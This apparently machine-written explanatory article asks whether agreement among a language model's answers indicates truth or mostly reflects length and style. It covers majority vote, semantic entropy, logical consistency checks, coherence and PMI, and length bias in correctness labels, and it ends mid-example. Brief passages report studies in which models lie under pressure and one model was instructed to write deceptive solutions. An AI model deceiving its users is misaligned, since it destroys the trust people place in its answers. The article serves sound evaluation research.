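# Does agreement between a language model's answers measure truthfulness, or only response length and style?

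## What is cross-question consistency, and why might it indicate truth?

Cross-question consistency is the degree to which a language model's answers to different but related questions fit together. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next piece of text, and it writes by making such predictions repeatedly. It can answer almost any question fluently, but fluency is weak evidence that an answer is right. Checking every answer against a reliable source is slow, and some questions have no such source. Researchers have tried to use agreement between the model's answers as a stand-in for truth because measuring it doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

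Suppose a user asks a model for an invented chemist's birth year, her age when she won a certain prize, and the year she won it. The model answers 1871, 40 and 1911, which are consistent. If it had answered 1871, 52 and 1911, the user would know without looking anything up that at least one answer was wrong, though not which one. Consistent answers can also be false. If the model answers 1881, 40 and 1921 when the true years are 1871 and 1911, its answers are consistent but both years are wrong. Consistency therefore doesn't prove that answers are true, but it may still make them more likely to be true, and the question is whether it does and why.

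### Four kinds of agreement

Researchers use "agreement" for at least four different measurements, and a result about one does not automatically hold for another.

| What the tester compares | Example with the chemist | What counts as agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated samples on one question | Her birth year, asked twenty times | The same year comes back |
| Paraphrases of one question | "What is her birth year?" and "In which year did her life begin?" | The same year comes back |
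| Logically linked questions | Birth year, age at the prize, year of the prize | All the answers can be true together |
| Topically related questions | Her field, her teachers, her laboratory | Each answer makes the others easier to predict |

Self-consistency is the share of repeated samples on one question that give the same answer. Samples differ because a model usually picks each piece of text partly at random. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) drew 40 outputs per question and kept the most frequent final answer. Matching answers are easy to count when they are numbers. For free-form answers, *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) drew 20 samples on each of 175 questions and used a second language model to sort them into mutually incompatible groups.

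Paraphrase tests change a question's wording but keep its meaning. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) ran a similar test in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, keeping the task the same and changing the surrounding context in ways irrelevant to it. Across 26 models and six benchmarks, answers that shifted less were more likely to be correct. Because the task did not change, this result concerns the stability of one answer and does not show that answers to different questions are consistent with each other.

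The answers to logically linked questions must follow certain rules to be consistent. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) lists several such rules from earlier work, including negation (a statement and its opposite must get opposite verdicts) and transitivity (if X implies Y and Y implies Z, then X implies Z). An earlier paper, *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2017), uses logical constraints, such as two categories being mutually exclusive, to estimate the error rates of classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) without any labelled examples.

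When questions are related by topic, their answers are linked statistically rather than by a rule that forces them to match. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) uses a measure called mutual predictability, which is high when a model can infer each answer from all the others. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail et al., 2026) uses a closely related measure called coherence, which reflects the probability a reference model assigns to a whole set of answers taken in sequence. The paper tests coherence on groups of about five related problems in applied mathematics.

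Cross-question consistency covers questions that are logically linked or topically related. Repeated samples and paraphrases test only one question at a time, and most of the published evidence is about repeated samples. This distinction is easy to miss because researchers use the terms differently. Novikova and colleagues found no commonly agreed definition of consistency, and some of the work they review uses "self-consistency" for a different property, the stability of a model's explanations.

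### Truthfulness, honesty, accuracy and faithfulness

*Truthful AI* (2021), a long study of what standards AI speech should meet, gives three definitions that are worth having exactly. For every statement S:

- a system is *truthful* if states(S) ⇒ true(S);
- a system is *honest* if states(S) ⇒ believes(S);
- a system is *undeluded* if believes(S) ⇒ true(S).

A system that is honest and has accurate beliefs must be truthful, but an honest system that is misinformed will repeat its mistakes. In practice, "truthful" allows for rare errors, since hardly anyone can make many statements without ever being wrong.

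People disagree about whether language models have beliefs, so Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, use a working definition based on consistency. They ask a model a factual question three times in neutral terms and, for yes-or-no questions, add two indirect questions about related details. If the answers are consistent, they count the answer as the model's belief; if not, they record "no belief". To measure accuracy, they compare the belief with the facts. To measure honesty, they compare it with what the model says under pressure to lie. They therefore use consistent answers to related questions as evidence of what a model believes, and test separately whether the belief is true. Among the models they tested, those trained with more computation were more accurate but, on the whole, less honest.

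Most machine-learning papers use "accuracy" more loosely, to mean the share of a system's outputs that match an answer key. Each answer gets a correctness label, which records whether it was judged correct. The label may come from an exact match, overlap with a reference text, a judge model or a person. These labels can be wrong, so accuracy in this sense does not exactly measure how often answers are true.

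An explanation is faithful if it reflects the process that led to the answer. A model might give the chemist's correct birth year with a made-up account of how it got there, so a true answer can come with an unfaithful explanation.

### The argument from agreement to truth

Put as premises, the case for the measure runs as follows.

1. True statements can all be true together, so true answers never clash.
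2. Errors scatter: wrong answers tend to differ from one another and from the truth.
3. So answers that agree are more likely to be true than answers that do not.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, many authors hold that coherence indicates truth without holding that truth consists in coherence. The case for scoring language models by consistency depends only on the weaker claim, that coherence indicates truth.

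A little arithmetic shows how much rides on the scattering of errors. Take sets of answers that are either wholly true, with probability p, or contain an error. Wholly true sets always fit. Let q be the share of faulty sets that fit as well. Then

P(true | fit) = p / (p + (1 − p)q).

With p = 0.5 and q = 0.1, a fit raises the probability of truth from 50% to about 91%. With q = 0.8, the probability rises only to about 56%. The arguments that follow are in effect about how large q is and what makes it large.

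True answers conflict only when a question is loosely worded. If "when she won the prize" can mean the announcement or the ceremony, two true answers may differ by a year. The bigger difficulty is that false answers can also be consistent with each other. If every date in the chemist's life is moved ten years later, the relations between the dates stay the same. A well-made conspiracy theory can likewise fit together a larger set of false claims.

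Qiu and colleagues answer this objection in two ways. First, their measure scores answers using a pretrained model that has already learned from a great deal of factual text, so a false story that contradicts this text starts with a low score. Second, they argue that a deceptive solution must avoid the true statements that would expose it, which makes it plausible alone but improbable beside honest work on related problems. They claim, without proof, that optimising for joint plausibility across many related contexts amounts to being truthful, and they caution that the false solutions in their experiment came from a model instructed to deceive. Their formal results are more modest. In their theorems, accuracy means matching a reference set of answers, and the guarantee is strongest when the pretrained model closely approximates the source of those answers. If the training text repeats a misconception,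 an answer's fit with that text does not protect against the error.

Agreement between answers might indicate truth because errors tend to scatter. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that correct lines of reasoning agree in their final answer more often than incorrect ones do, and the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the same intuition. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right in only 30% of its samples but can still win a majority vote, provided its wrong answers are diverse. If the other 70% are spread evenly over ten wrong answers, each gets 7%, and the right answer wins. If 40% of the samples share one wrong answer, the vote picks that answer instead. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so a vote among many samples from a model that is right 30% of the time will settle on the error.

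Errors also have shared causes. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) coined the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is probable given the model's training text. One of its examples is the claim that coughing can help stop a heart attack. A model that has learned this claim will tend to repeat it when sampled again. Such a repeated wrong answer is called a self-consistent error. There is also no obvious reason for the model's answers to related questions about coughing and hearts to contradict the claim.

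Vague answers also agree easily. "She lived in the nineteenth century and won the prize as an adult" is consistent with almost any other answer. Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so a model that says "No comment" to every question is perfectly truthful. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* likewise counts consistent refusal as coherent. Such a model would score perfectly on both agreement and truthfulness while telling the user nothing, and in a dataset with many such answers, the two would rise together without reflecting any knowledge. Lin and colleagues guard against this by also scoring informativeness. The effect was large in the models of 2021. The best one gave true answers to 58% of their questions, but answers that were both true and informative to only 21%.

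### The rival explanation

Answers may also agree because they look alike, with the same length, smooth phrasing, opening formula or layout. An agreement score that is sensitive to these surface features will be high whether or not the content is true.

Wen and colleagues' method assigns labels such as "true" and "false" to many claims at once and looks for the assignment in which each label is most predictable from the rest. Giving every claim the same label scores very well but is useless, so they had to add logical rules, for instance that two different answers to one maths problem cannot both be true. They also tested the method on a task designed to make it fail, in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun was not part of the model's concept of a good poem. Mutual predictability finds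 a pattern that is already salient to the model, which could be truth but could also be length or tone.

Length can affect an answer's score when the score is based on *token log-probabilities*. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a probability based on the text before it. The logarithm of that probability is zero for a token with probability 1 and more negative for less likely tokens. Adding up the logarithms gives a score for the whole answer. If every token has probability 1/2, a 10-token answer scores −10 (in base 2) and a 20-token answer scores −20, even though their tokens are equally likely. Dividing by the number of tokens removes this difference. When Wang and colleagues weighted one large model's votes on school maths problems by raw probability, 59.9% of the chosen answers were correct. With probabilities adjusted for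 length, 74.1% were correct, about the same as with a plain majority vote.

*Correlation* measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no such tendency. Ren and colleagues compared rankings of models and found that training computation had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty.

*AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A high AUROC shows that a score separates right from wrong answers on the data tested, but not why it does so.

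A *confounder* is a third factor that affects both agreement and truth and so creates an association between them. Answer length could well be one. If each claim in an answer has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, a one-claim answer is entirely true 95% of the time and a ten-claim answer about 60% of the time. Each extra claim could also contradict another answer. Short answers would then be true more often and agree more often, so a score that measured only brevity would appear to measure truth.

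Length could instead be a *mediator*, a step on the path from a cause to its effect. A model that learned the chemist's birth year in training may reply "1871" and stop, while a model that didn't may pad and hedge. Brevity is then part of how knowledge produces agreement, so an analyst who subtracts the effect of length also removes some of the real signal. The same correlations between length, agreement and truth are compatible with either account. Changing the length of an answer while keeping its claims fixed is a more direct way to test how much of the score depends on length alone.

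## How is agreement between answers scored?

How much length and style can affect an agreement score depends on how the score is calculated. The simplest scores count identical answers to one question, while the most complex add up the probabilities a language model assigns to answers to several questions.

### Majority share

Suppose a model answers the question about the chemist's birth year ten times, giving 1871 seven times, 1881 twice and 1875 once. The majority share is

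C = n_maj / K,

where K is the number of answers and n_maj is the number that match the most common one. Here C = 7/10 = 0.7. When the answers are repeated samples on one question, this is self-consistency. A tester needs only the answers and a rule for deciding when two of them match.

Two answers usually count as agreeing only if their text is identical, which works for numbers and multiple-choice letters. Oh and Lee (2025) explain in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* that this rule fails for summaries, explanations and computer code, because two such answers can mean the same thing in different words. Even short answers such as "1871" and "in 1871" count as different unless the tester first removes the extra word.

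C also depends on the number of possible answers. It can't fall below 0.5 on a yes-or-no question, but it can fall to 0.1 on an open question with ten samples. So 0.6 is weak agreement on a yes-or-no question and fairly strong agreement on an open one. In both cases, a wrong answer that the model keeps repeating raises C just as a correct answer would.

One way to extend the vote to long answers is to put all the candidates in one prompt and ask the model which is most consistent with the rest. Oh and Lee note that the model sometimes picks a more accurate answer that disagrees with the majority. That helps a user who wants the right answer, but the choice then no longer measures agreement. Their own method adds six specially trained tokens to the end of each answer and uses them to turn the answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then selects the answer whose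 vector is most similar to the others.

### Pairwise agreement

Another approach is to compare the answers two at a time. Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022), in *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, define the consistency of n answers as

Cons = [1 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ f(yᵢ, yⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j,

where f is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't, or a value in between. The ten birth-year answers form 90 ordered pairs. The seven answers of 1871 give 42 matching pairs and the two answers of 1881 give 2 more, so the score is 44/90, or about 0.49. If all three minority answers had been 1881, the score would have been 48/90, or about 0.53, while the majority share would have stayed at 0.7. Pairwise agreement thus rises when the wrong answers agree with each other.

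Raj and colleagues applied the formula to answers to paraphrased questions. They generated 8,956 paraphrases of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA and kept 3,962 after filtering. Filtering matters because two correct answers can disagree if a paraphrase changes the question's meaning.

For free text, the scoring function f is difficult to choose. An *entailment model* estimates whether one statement follows from another, so it can score "She was born in 1871" and "Her birth year was 1871" as agreeing. An *embedding model* turns texts into vectors and measures how similar the vectors are. Similar sentences can still contradict each other, as "She was born in 1871" and "She was born in 1881" do.

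To see which kind of judge works better, Raj and colleagues had three volunteers label 903 pairs of answers as consistent or inconsistent. The entailment score had a correlation of 0.70 with the volunteers' labels, compared with 0.54 for BERTScore, which compares embeddings, and 0.32 for a measure of shared words. BERTScore also varied little from model to model. For randomly sampled answers from the smallest model tested, BERTScore was 86%, while the entailment score was only 5%. Any such error in f becomes an error in the consistency score.

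In a larger comparison with human judgement, *Estimating LLM Consistency*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the automated scores they tested, including semantic entropy, generally didn't match human ratings well. They sampled ten answers to each of 100 prompts and asked 2,976 people to rate how similar in meaning pairs of answers were. Each answer's human score was its average similarity to the other nine, and each prompt's score was the average over its ten answers. The automated scores matched the human ones less well on prompts from real users than on standard test questions.

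Agreement can be scored for each answer or for the whole prompt, and the choice matters when a tester wants to predict truth. Only a score for each answer can rank a correct answer above a wrong one to the same question, because a score for the whole prompt ranks questions by how much the model's answers vary.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how widely repeated answers to one question spread across different meanings. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes the procedure. A program takes the answers one at a time. If an answer and a member of an existing group each entail the other, the program adds the answer to that group; otherwise it starts a new group. With p_k as the share of answers in group k, the entropy is

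H = −Σ p_k log p_k.

For the ten birth-year answers, the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and H is about 0.80 using natural logarithms. If the three minority answers had all been 1881, H would have been about 0.61. A lower value means more agreement. H is zero when all the answers have the same meaning and reaches its maximum, log K, when every answer has a different meaning. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false output, divides H by log K to give a result between 0 and 1. The ten answers then score about 0.35.

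Researchers use the name for more than one calculation. A second version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, so length can affect the result through the token log-probabilities. *OpenHalDet* (2026), another benchmark, uses these weights unless they are missing or invalid, in which case it weights answers equally. The rule for grouping answers also varies. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) replaces entailment with a multilingual embedding model and groups answers whose similarity exceeds 0.75. This makes results easier to compare across languages, but two sentences that differ only in the year could easily pass the threshold.

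Requiring entailment in both directions has the opposite weakness. "She was born in 1871 in Lyon" entails "She was born in 1871", but the shorter sentence doesn't entail the longer one, so the program may put them in separate groups even though they agree on the year. But ten ways of saying "I don't know" would form one group and give an entropy of zero, the best possible value.

### Violations of logical constraints

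The scores described so far work only when the answers could be the same. Answers to logically linked questions usually differ, so a tester instead checks whether the answers follow the rule that links them.

Much of the work on such checks uses forecasts, because nobody can look up the answers yet. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) gives simple formulas. If a model gives probability Pr(A) to an event and Pr(not A) to its opposite, the violation is

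|Pr(A) − (1 − Pr(not A))|.

In another check, the model forecasts a quantity that can only move in one direction, such as the men's 100-metre world record in 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. The violation is (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between the order of the years and the order of the forecasts, with its sign chosen so that ρ is 1 when the forecasts always move in the right direction. Violations above 0.2 count as strong.

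Random variation between answers can also break a rule. To estimate how often this happened with paraphrases, the researchers asked exactly the same question four times. They found that randomness explained less than 20% of the strong violations.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the method to ten rules. In the table, F(P) is the probability the forecaster gives to P. The last column shows whether a forecaster that answered 50% to every question would pass.

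| Check | Condition | Passes with 50% everywhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | Yes |
| Paraphrase | F(P) = F(Q), if P and Q are equivalent | Yes |
| Consequence | F(P) ≤ F(Q), if P implies Q | Yes |
| And-or | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) | Yes |
| And | max(F(P) + F(Q) − 1, 0) ≤ F(P and Q) ≤ min(F(P), F(Q)) | Yes |
| Or | max(F(P), F(Q)) ≤ F(P or Q) ≤ min(1, F(P) + F(Q)) | Yes |
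| But | F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(not P and Q) | No |
| Conditional | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) | No |
| Double conditional | F(P) × F(Q given P) × F(R given P and Q) = F(P and Q and R) | No |
| Expected evidence | F(P) = F(P given Q) × F(Q) + F(P given not Q) × (1 − F(Q)) | Yes |

A forecaster that knew nothing could therefore pass seven of the ten checks by always answering 50%. The conditional checks are harder to pass this way because they involve multiplying probabilities.

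The size of a violation matters as well as its existence. Suppose a forecaster gives both main parties a 60% chance of winning the same election. A trader could sell a ticket on each party for 60 cents, with each ticket paying $1 if that party wins. The trader would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. Paleka and colleagues turn this idea into a common scale by calculating the profit that a trader could guarantee against a particular kind of automated market. For negation, with x = F(P) and y = F(not P), the result is

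V = −2 log(√(x(1 − y)) + √((1 − x)y)).

The formula gives V = 0 when x + y = 1. The simple difference is 0.1 both for x = 0.5 and y = 0.6 and for x = 0.89 and y = 0.01, but V is about 0.01 for the first pair and about 0.06 for the second. V is higher for the second because a forecaster loses more from an error near 0 or 1, where it is the difference between a rare event and a very rare one. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when V is at least 0.01.

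Paleka and colleagues had a language model write each linked question, then used another model call to reject sets that didn't have the intended logical structure. They also ranked possible pairs by relevance, to avoid odd combinations such as a company's value given a country's rice harvest. They put each question to the forecaster separately, so that it couldn't adjust one answer to match another.

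A model can also get better at one consistency check without becoming more consistent in general. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, the researchers told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and then answer both together. The share of strong violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% for negation but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% for paraphrases.

### Coherence, mutual predictability and PMI

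For questions related only by topic, a reference model, the language model that scores the answers, can estimate how much each answer changes the probability of the others. In Qiu and colleagues' notation, simplified here, the answers are a₁, …, aₙ and each probability takes the corresponding question as given:

- coherence = Σ log₂ P(aᵢ | a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)
- mutual predictability = Σ log₂ P(aᵢ | all the other answers)
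- PMI = coherence − Σ log₂ P(aᵢ)

Coherence adds up the log-probability of each answer given the ones before it. This sum equals the logarithm of the joint probability, the probability that all the answers occur together. Mutual predictability conditions each answer on all the others, including later ones. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) subtracts the log-probabilities that the answers have when the model scores them separately.

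Qiu and colleagues illustrate coherence with two questions about which sauce someone uses on burgers and which on fries. In their example, 30% of people use mayonnaise on both, and nobody uses it on only one. Mustard on burgers has a probability of 0.35, and so does ketchup on fries. Half of the people who use mustard on burgers use ketchup on fries, so the joint probability is 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175. The first two rows of the table follow from these numbers, and the last two are hypothetical.

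| Pair of answers | Separate probabilities | Joint probability | Coherence (bits) | Mutual predictability (bits) | PMI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayonnaise on both | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.3 | −1.74 | 0 | 1.74 |
| Mustard, then ketchup | 0.35 and 0.35 | 0.175 | −2.51 | −2 | 0.51 |
| Two common, unrelated answers | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.81 | −0.30 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Two rare answers that always occur together | 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.01 | −6.64 | 0 | 6.64 |

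For mayonnaise, coherence is log₂ 0.3 + log₂ 1, or about −1.74 bits. The second term is zero because everyone who puts mayonnaise on burgers also puts it on fries. The separate log-probabilities add up to about −3.47 bits, and PMI is coherence minus that sum, or about 1.74 bits. For mustard and ketchup, coherence is log₂ 0.35 + log₂ 0.5, or about −2.51 bits. The separate log-probabilities add up to about −3.03 bits, so PMI is about 0.51 bits. Mustard and ketchup are each more popular than mayonnaise, but the two mayonnaise answers fit together better, so their PMI is higher.

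The two common answers in the third row have the highest coherence in the table, but only because each is probable alone, as a stock reply or a widely believed claim might be. PMI subtracts that part, which leaves zero because neither answer makes the other more likely. A positive PMI means the answers are more probable together than they would be if they were independent.

PMI subtracts out how likely each answer is alone, but links unrelated to truth can still raise it. As the fourth row shows, two rare answers that always occur together have a very high PMI, whether they are parts of an obscure truth or of an elaborate invention. Shared wording can also raise PMI, because if one answer opens with an unusual phrase, a reference model given that answer will assign the phrase a much higher probability in the next one.

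A procedure that favours coherence can pull answers strongly towards a shared style, as an experiment by Qiu and colleagues shows. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 12 scientific questions and 4 emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost a job. Over 2,048 rounds, the model rewrote its answers with its other answers in view. The scientific answers drifted towards the style of the emotional ones, until an answer about photosynthesis included the phrase "biochemical becoming". The researchers measured style, not correctness, and describe the set-up as lightly cherry-picked. Two other set-ups gave similar but less consistent results.

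In theory, the order of the answers shouldn't affect coherence, because a joint probability doesn't depend on order. But a language model's predictions can change when the same answers are reordered, and Qiu and colleagues have no formal limit on the size of this error. Mutual predictability doesn't fully remove the problem, because the other answers must still appear in some order in the prompt.

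### What the scores cost

Generating the answers often takes the most computation, since ten samples need roughly ten times as much as one. The table shows the further work needed for ten answers.

| Score | Further work for ten answers | Type of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Majority share | Counting | Short and exact |
| Pairwise agreement | 45 comparisons, or 90 if direction matters | Exact or free text, depending on the judge |
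| Semantic entropy | Up to 90 entailment judgements | Free text |
| Logical violations | Arithmetic, after someone has built the linked questions | Probabilities, numbers or yes/no |
| Coherence | One pass through all ten answers in sequence | Free text |
| PMI | The same pass, plus ten separate ones | Free text |
| Mutual predictability | Ten passes, each with the other nine answers in view | Free text in principle, usually a few fixed options |

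Oh and Lee measured how much time scoring ten candidate answers added on three models. Counting exact matches added at most 0.002% to generation time, while asking the model to choose among the candidates added between 7% and 18%. Oh and Lee's vector method added less than 1%. For semantic entropy, the number of comparisons can grow with the square of the number of samples. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes a Bayesian estimate that needs less computation. It treats the entropy as uncertain and calculates which values are plausible given the answers so far.

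Searching for the set of answers with the best mutual predictability takes a lot of computation, because the program must recalculate the score for many candidate sets. Qiu and colleagues say this is why Wen and colleagues' method works only when each question has a few possible answers. All three probability-based scores need a reference model whose token probabilities are available. This can be a different and much smaller model than the one that wrote the answers. Qiu and colleagues used a model with 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to score solutions written by GPT-5.

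## How can length and style distort the score and the truth labels?

Researchers test whether agreement predicts truth by comparing an agreement score with correctness labels. Length and style can affect both. If short answers get higher agreement scores and the labels are also biased towards short answers, the score will appear to predict truth even when it measures only brevity.

### Length in probability-based scores

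Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so the total and the per-token average can rank two answers in opposite orders. Suppose one answer has 20 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5, and another has 60 tokens with an average of −0.4. The first has the higher total (−10 against −24), but the second has the higher average. If seeing the model's other answers raises the log-probability of every token by 0.1, the total rises by 2 for the first answer and by 6 for the second, while the average rises by 0.1 for both.

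| Score | 20-token answer | 60-token answer | Which scores higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | −10 | −24 | Short |
| Average per token | −0.5 | −0.4 | Long |
| Total gain from the other answers (PMI) | 2 | 6 | Long |

Coherence and mutual predictability are totals, so they tend to favour short answers. PMI removes this penalty, but it still adds up gains, so it can favour long answers. In their test on maths problems, Qiu and colleagues plot both total log-probability and PMI against solution length, so readers can compare solutions of similar length. All these totals also depend on the number of answers, so a set of five and a set of six aren't directly comparable.

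Dividing by the number of tokens creates a different problem, because padding can then lower the score without changing the claim. If the chemist's birth year is the only token that gains anything, and it gains 2, the average gain is 0.1 in a 20-token answer but about 0.03 in a 60-token answer that gives the same year.

Scores averaged over tokens can also change with length. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) tested this on translation, school maths and summarisation, with 2,000 items from each dataset. Two of the scores were averages over tokens: perplexity, which is lower when a model gives its tokens higher probabilities, and mean token entropy, which measures uncertainty about the next token. Both fell as outputs got longer, so longer outputs looked more certain. One likely reason is that later words are easier to predict because more text comes before them.

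Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, measured how strongly eight such scores depend on length in question answering. They used rank correlation, which compares the order of two sets of values. With higher scores representing more confidence, the probability of the whole answer had a correlation of −0.9 with length. Perplexity had a correlation of 0.3, so it made longer answers look slightly more confident. Semantic entropy, the only one of these measures that compares the meanings of repeated answers, had a correlation of 0.1 without length adjustment and −0.3 with it, so the adjustment made the dependence on length stronger.

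Measuring agreement as the share of answers that give the most common final number avoids these problems because it ignores the rest of each answer. This share can still correlate with length if hard questions produce both longer answers and more disagreement.

### Shared wording and refusals

Shared wording can raise PMI enough to outweigh a contradiction. Suppose two answers open with the same eight-token phrase, and the first answer raises the probability of each of those tokens in the second from 0.3 to 0.95. That adds about 13.3 bits to PMI. If the year in the second answer contradicts the first, its probability might fall from 0.1 to 0.01, which subtracts 3.3 bits and leaves a PMI of about 10 bits. Two answers that agree but share no wording might have a PMI of only 2.3 bits, if the first raises the probability of the year in the second from 0.1 to 0.5.

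Boilerplate can raise embedding similarity in the same way. In a simplified model, each answer's vector has a shared part of size s, from the boilerplate, and a separate part of size d, from the content. If the separate parts are unrelated, the similarity of the two vectors is s²/(s² + d²). This is 0.5 when s equals d. When s is twice d, it is 0.8, which passes a threshold of 0.75 even though the two answers share no content.

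Refusals also agree with each other, and their effect on a test depends on how the researcher labels them. Suppose a model answers 40 questions correctly and 40 wrongly, and refuses 20 in identical words. The refusals get the highest possible agreement score, and agreement is unrelated to truth among the other answers. If refusals count as truthful, as in Lin and colleagues' work, agreement appears to predict truth, with an AUROC of 0.67. If they count as wrong, as in *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of methods for detecting false output, agreement appears to predict error, with an AUROC of 0.33. Leaving them out gives 0.5, which is no better than chance.

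### Length in the correctness labels

Researchers often label answers automatically by comparing them with a reference answer. A common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. Precision divides the length of this sequence by the number of words in the model's answer, and recall divides it by the number in the reference. The F1 score combines the two:

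F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The researcher then chooses a threshold above which an answer counts as correct. The table shows the effect when the reference answer is "1871".

| Model's answer | F1 | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1871 | 1.00 | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| She was born in 1871 | 0.33 | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
| The chemist was born in Lyon in 1871 | 0.22 | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
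| She was born in 1881 | 0.00 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

A 20-word sentence containing the right year would fail at all three thresholds. Word overlap can also give a false answer a high score. If the reference is "She was born in 1871", the answer "She was born in 1881" matches four of the five words and gets an F1 of 0.8.

Santilli and colleagues compared seven labelling methods. ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L and the F1 score from the SQuAD question set count the words an answer shares with the reference answer. BERTScore and SentenceBERT compare embeddings. AlignScore is a model trained to check whether two texts are factually consistent. The last method uses a general language model, Qwen2.5-72B, instructed to judge the answer against the reference. Four models with about 7 billion parameters each (Falcon, Qwen2.5 and two versions of Mistral) answered questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open and SimpleQA.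 They were told to answer in "a single brief but complete sentence", which is usually longer than the reference.

To check the labels, four people judged each of 450 answers by Qwen2.5-7B, 150 from each question set except SQuAD. Their agreement with each other, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.83 to 0.86, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The table gives Santilli and colleagues' results for each method.

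| Labelling method | Threshold | Kappa with the four people | Rank correlation with answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.1 | 0.45–0.47 | −0.7 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.1 | 0.45–0.47 | −0.7 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.3 | 0.20–0.21 | −0.6 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| SQuAD F1 | 0.3 | 0.17–0.21 | −0.6 |
| BERTScore | 0.8 | 0.13–0.16 | −0.7 |
| SentenceBERT | 0.4 | 0.47–0.50 | −0.5 |
| SentenceBERT | 0.9 | 0 | −0.4 |
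| ROUGE-L recall | 1.0 | 0.71–0.75 | 0.0 |
| AlignScore | 0.5 | 0.82–0.87 | −0.1 |
| Language-model judge | None | 0.80–0.85 | 0.0 |

AlignScore and the judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, and the labels from these two methods had almost no association with answer length. Most of the other methods labeled short answers "correct" more often than long ones and agreed with people much less.

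No single ROUGE-L threshold worked well across datasets. On TriviaQA, a threshold of 0.1 gave a kappa of 0.41 to 0.47, and a threshold of 0.3 gave less than 0.1. On SimpleQA, the lower threshold gave 0.10 to 0.13 and the higher one gave 0.38 to 0.48. ROUGE-L recall avoids the length penalty because it ignores extra words, but a model can then score well by listing several answers. For example, "She was born in 1871, 1875 or 1881" gets perfect recall if the reference answer is any one of those years.

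The human labels are also limited, because they measure whether an answer contains the requested fact, not whether everything in it is true. Under the instructions, labelers had to ignore their own knowledge and decide whether the answer meant the same as the reference. Extra detail was acceptable unless it introduced a contradiction, so an answer with the right birth year and the wrong birthplace could count as correct.

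### When errors in the labels bias AUROC

Wrong labels don't always favour one score over another. Santilli and colleagues derive what happens when label errors are independent of the score, both among answers that are really correct and among those that are really wrong. Let A be the AUROC that perfect labels would give. Let a be the share of "correct" labels that are right, and b the share of "wrong" labels that are right. A tester draws one answer labelled "correct" and one labelled "wrong".

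1. With probability ab, both labels are right, and the score ranks the pair properly with probability A.
2. With probability (1 − a)(1 − b), both labels are wrong, so the pair is the wrong way round and the probability is 1 − A.
3. Otherwise, the two answers are both correct or both wrong in reality, and the probability is 0.5.

Adding these cases together and simplifying gives

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1)(A − 0.5).

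With a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.71, and a true AUROC of 0.70 becomes 0.64. Label errors of this kind move every AUROC towards 0.5, but the better score still has the higher AUROC on average as long as a + b is greater than 1. In a small sample, chance could still reverse the order.

The formula no longer holds if the labelling errors depend on the score. The measured AUROC is too high if the labels wrongly mark answers as correct more often when the score indicates high confidence, and too low if they do so more often when it indicates low confidence. The size of the AUROC error differs between scores, so their ranking can change. A score and a labelling method usually don't use each other's output, so the connection between the score and the labelling errors must come from something in the question or answer that affects both, such as length.

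Suppose a model gives 100 short answers and 100 long ones, and half of each are true. One score measures only brevity, and another has a true AUROC of 0.70 and is unrelated to length. The labelling method wrongly marks 30 of the 100 true answers as false.

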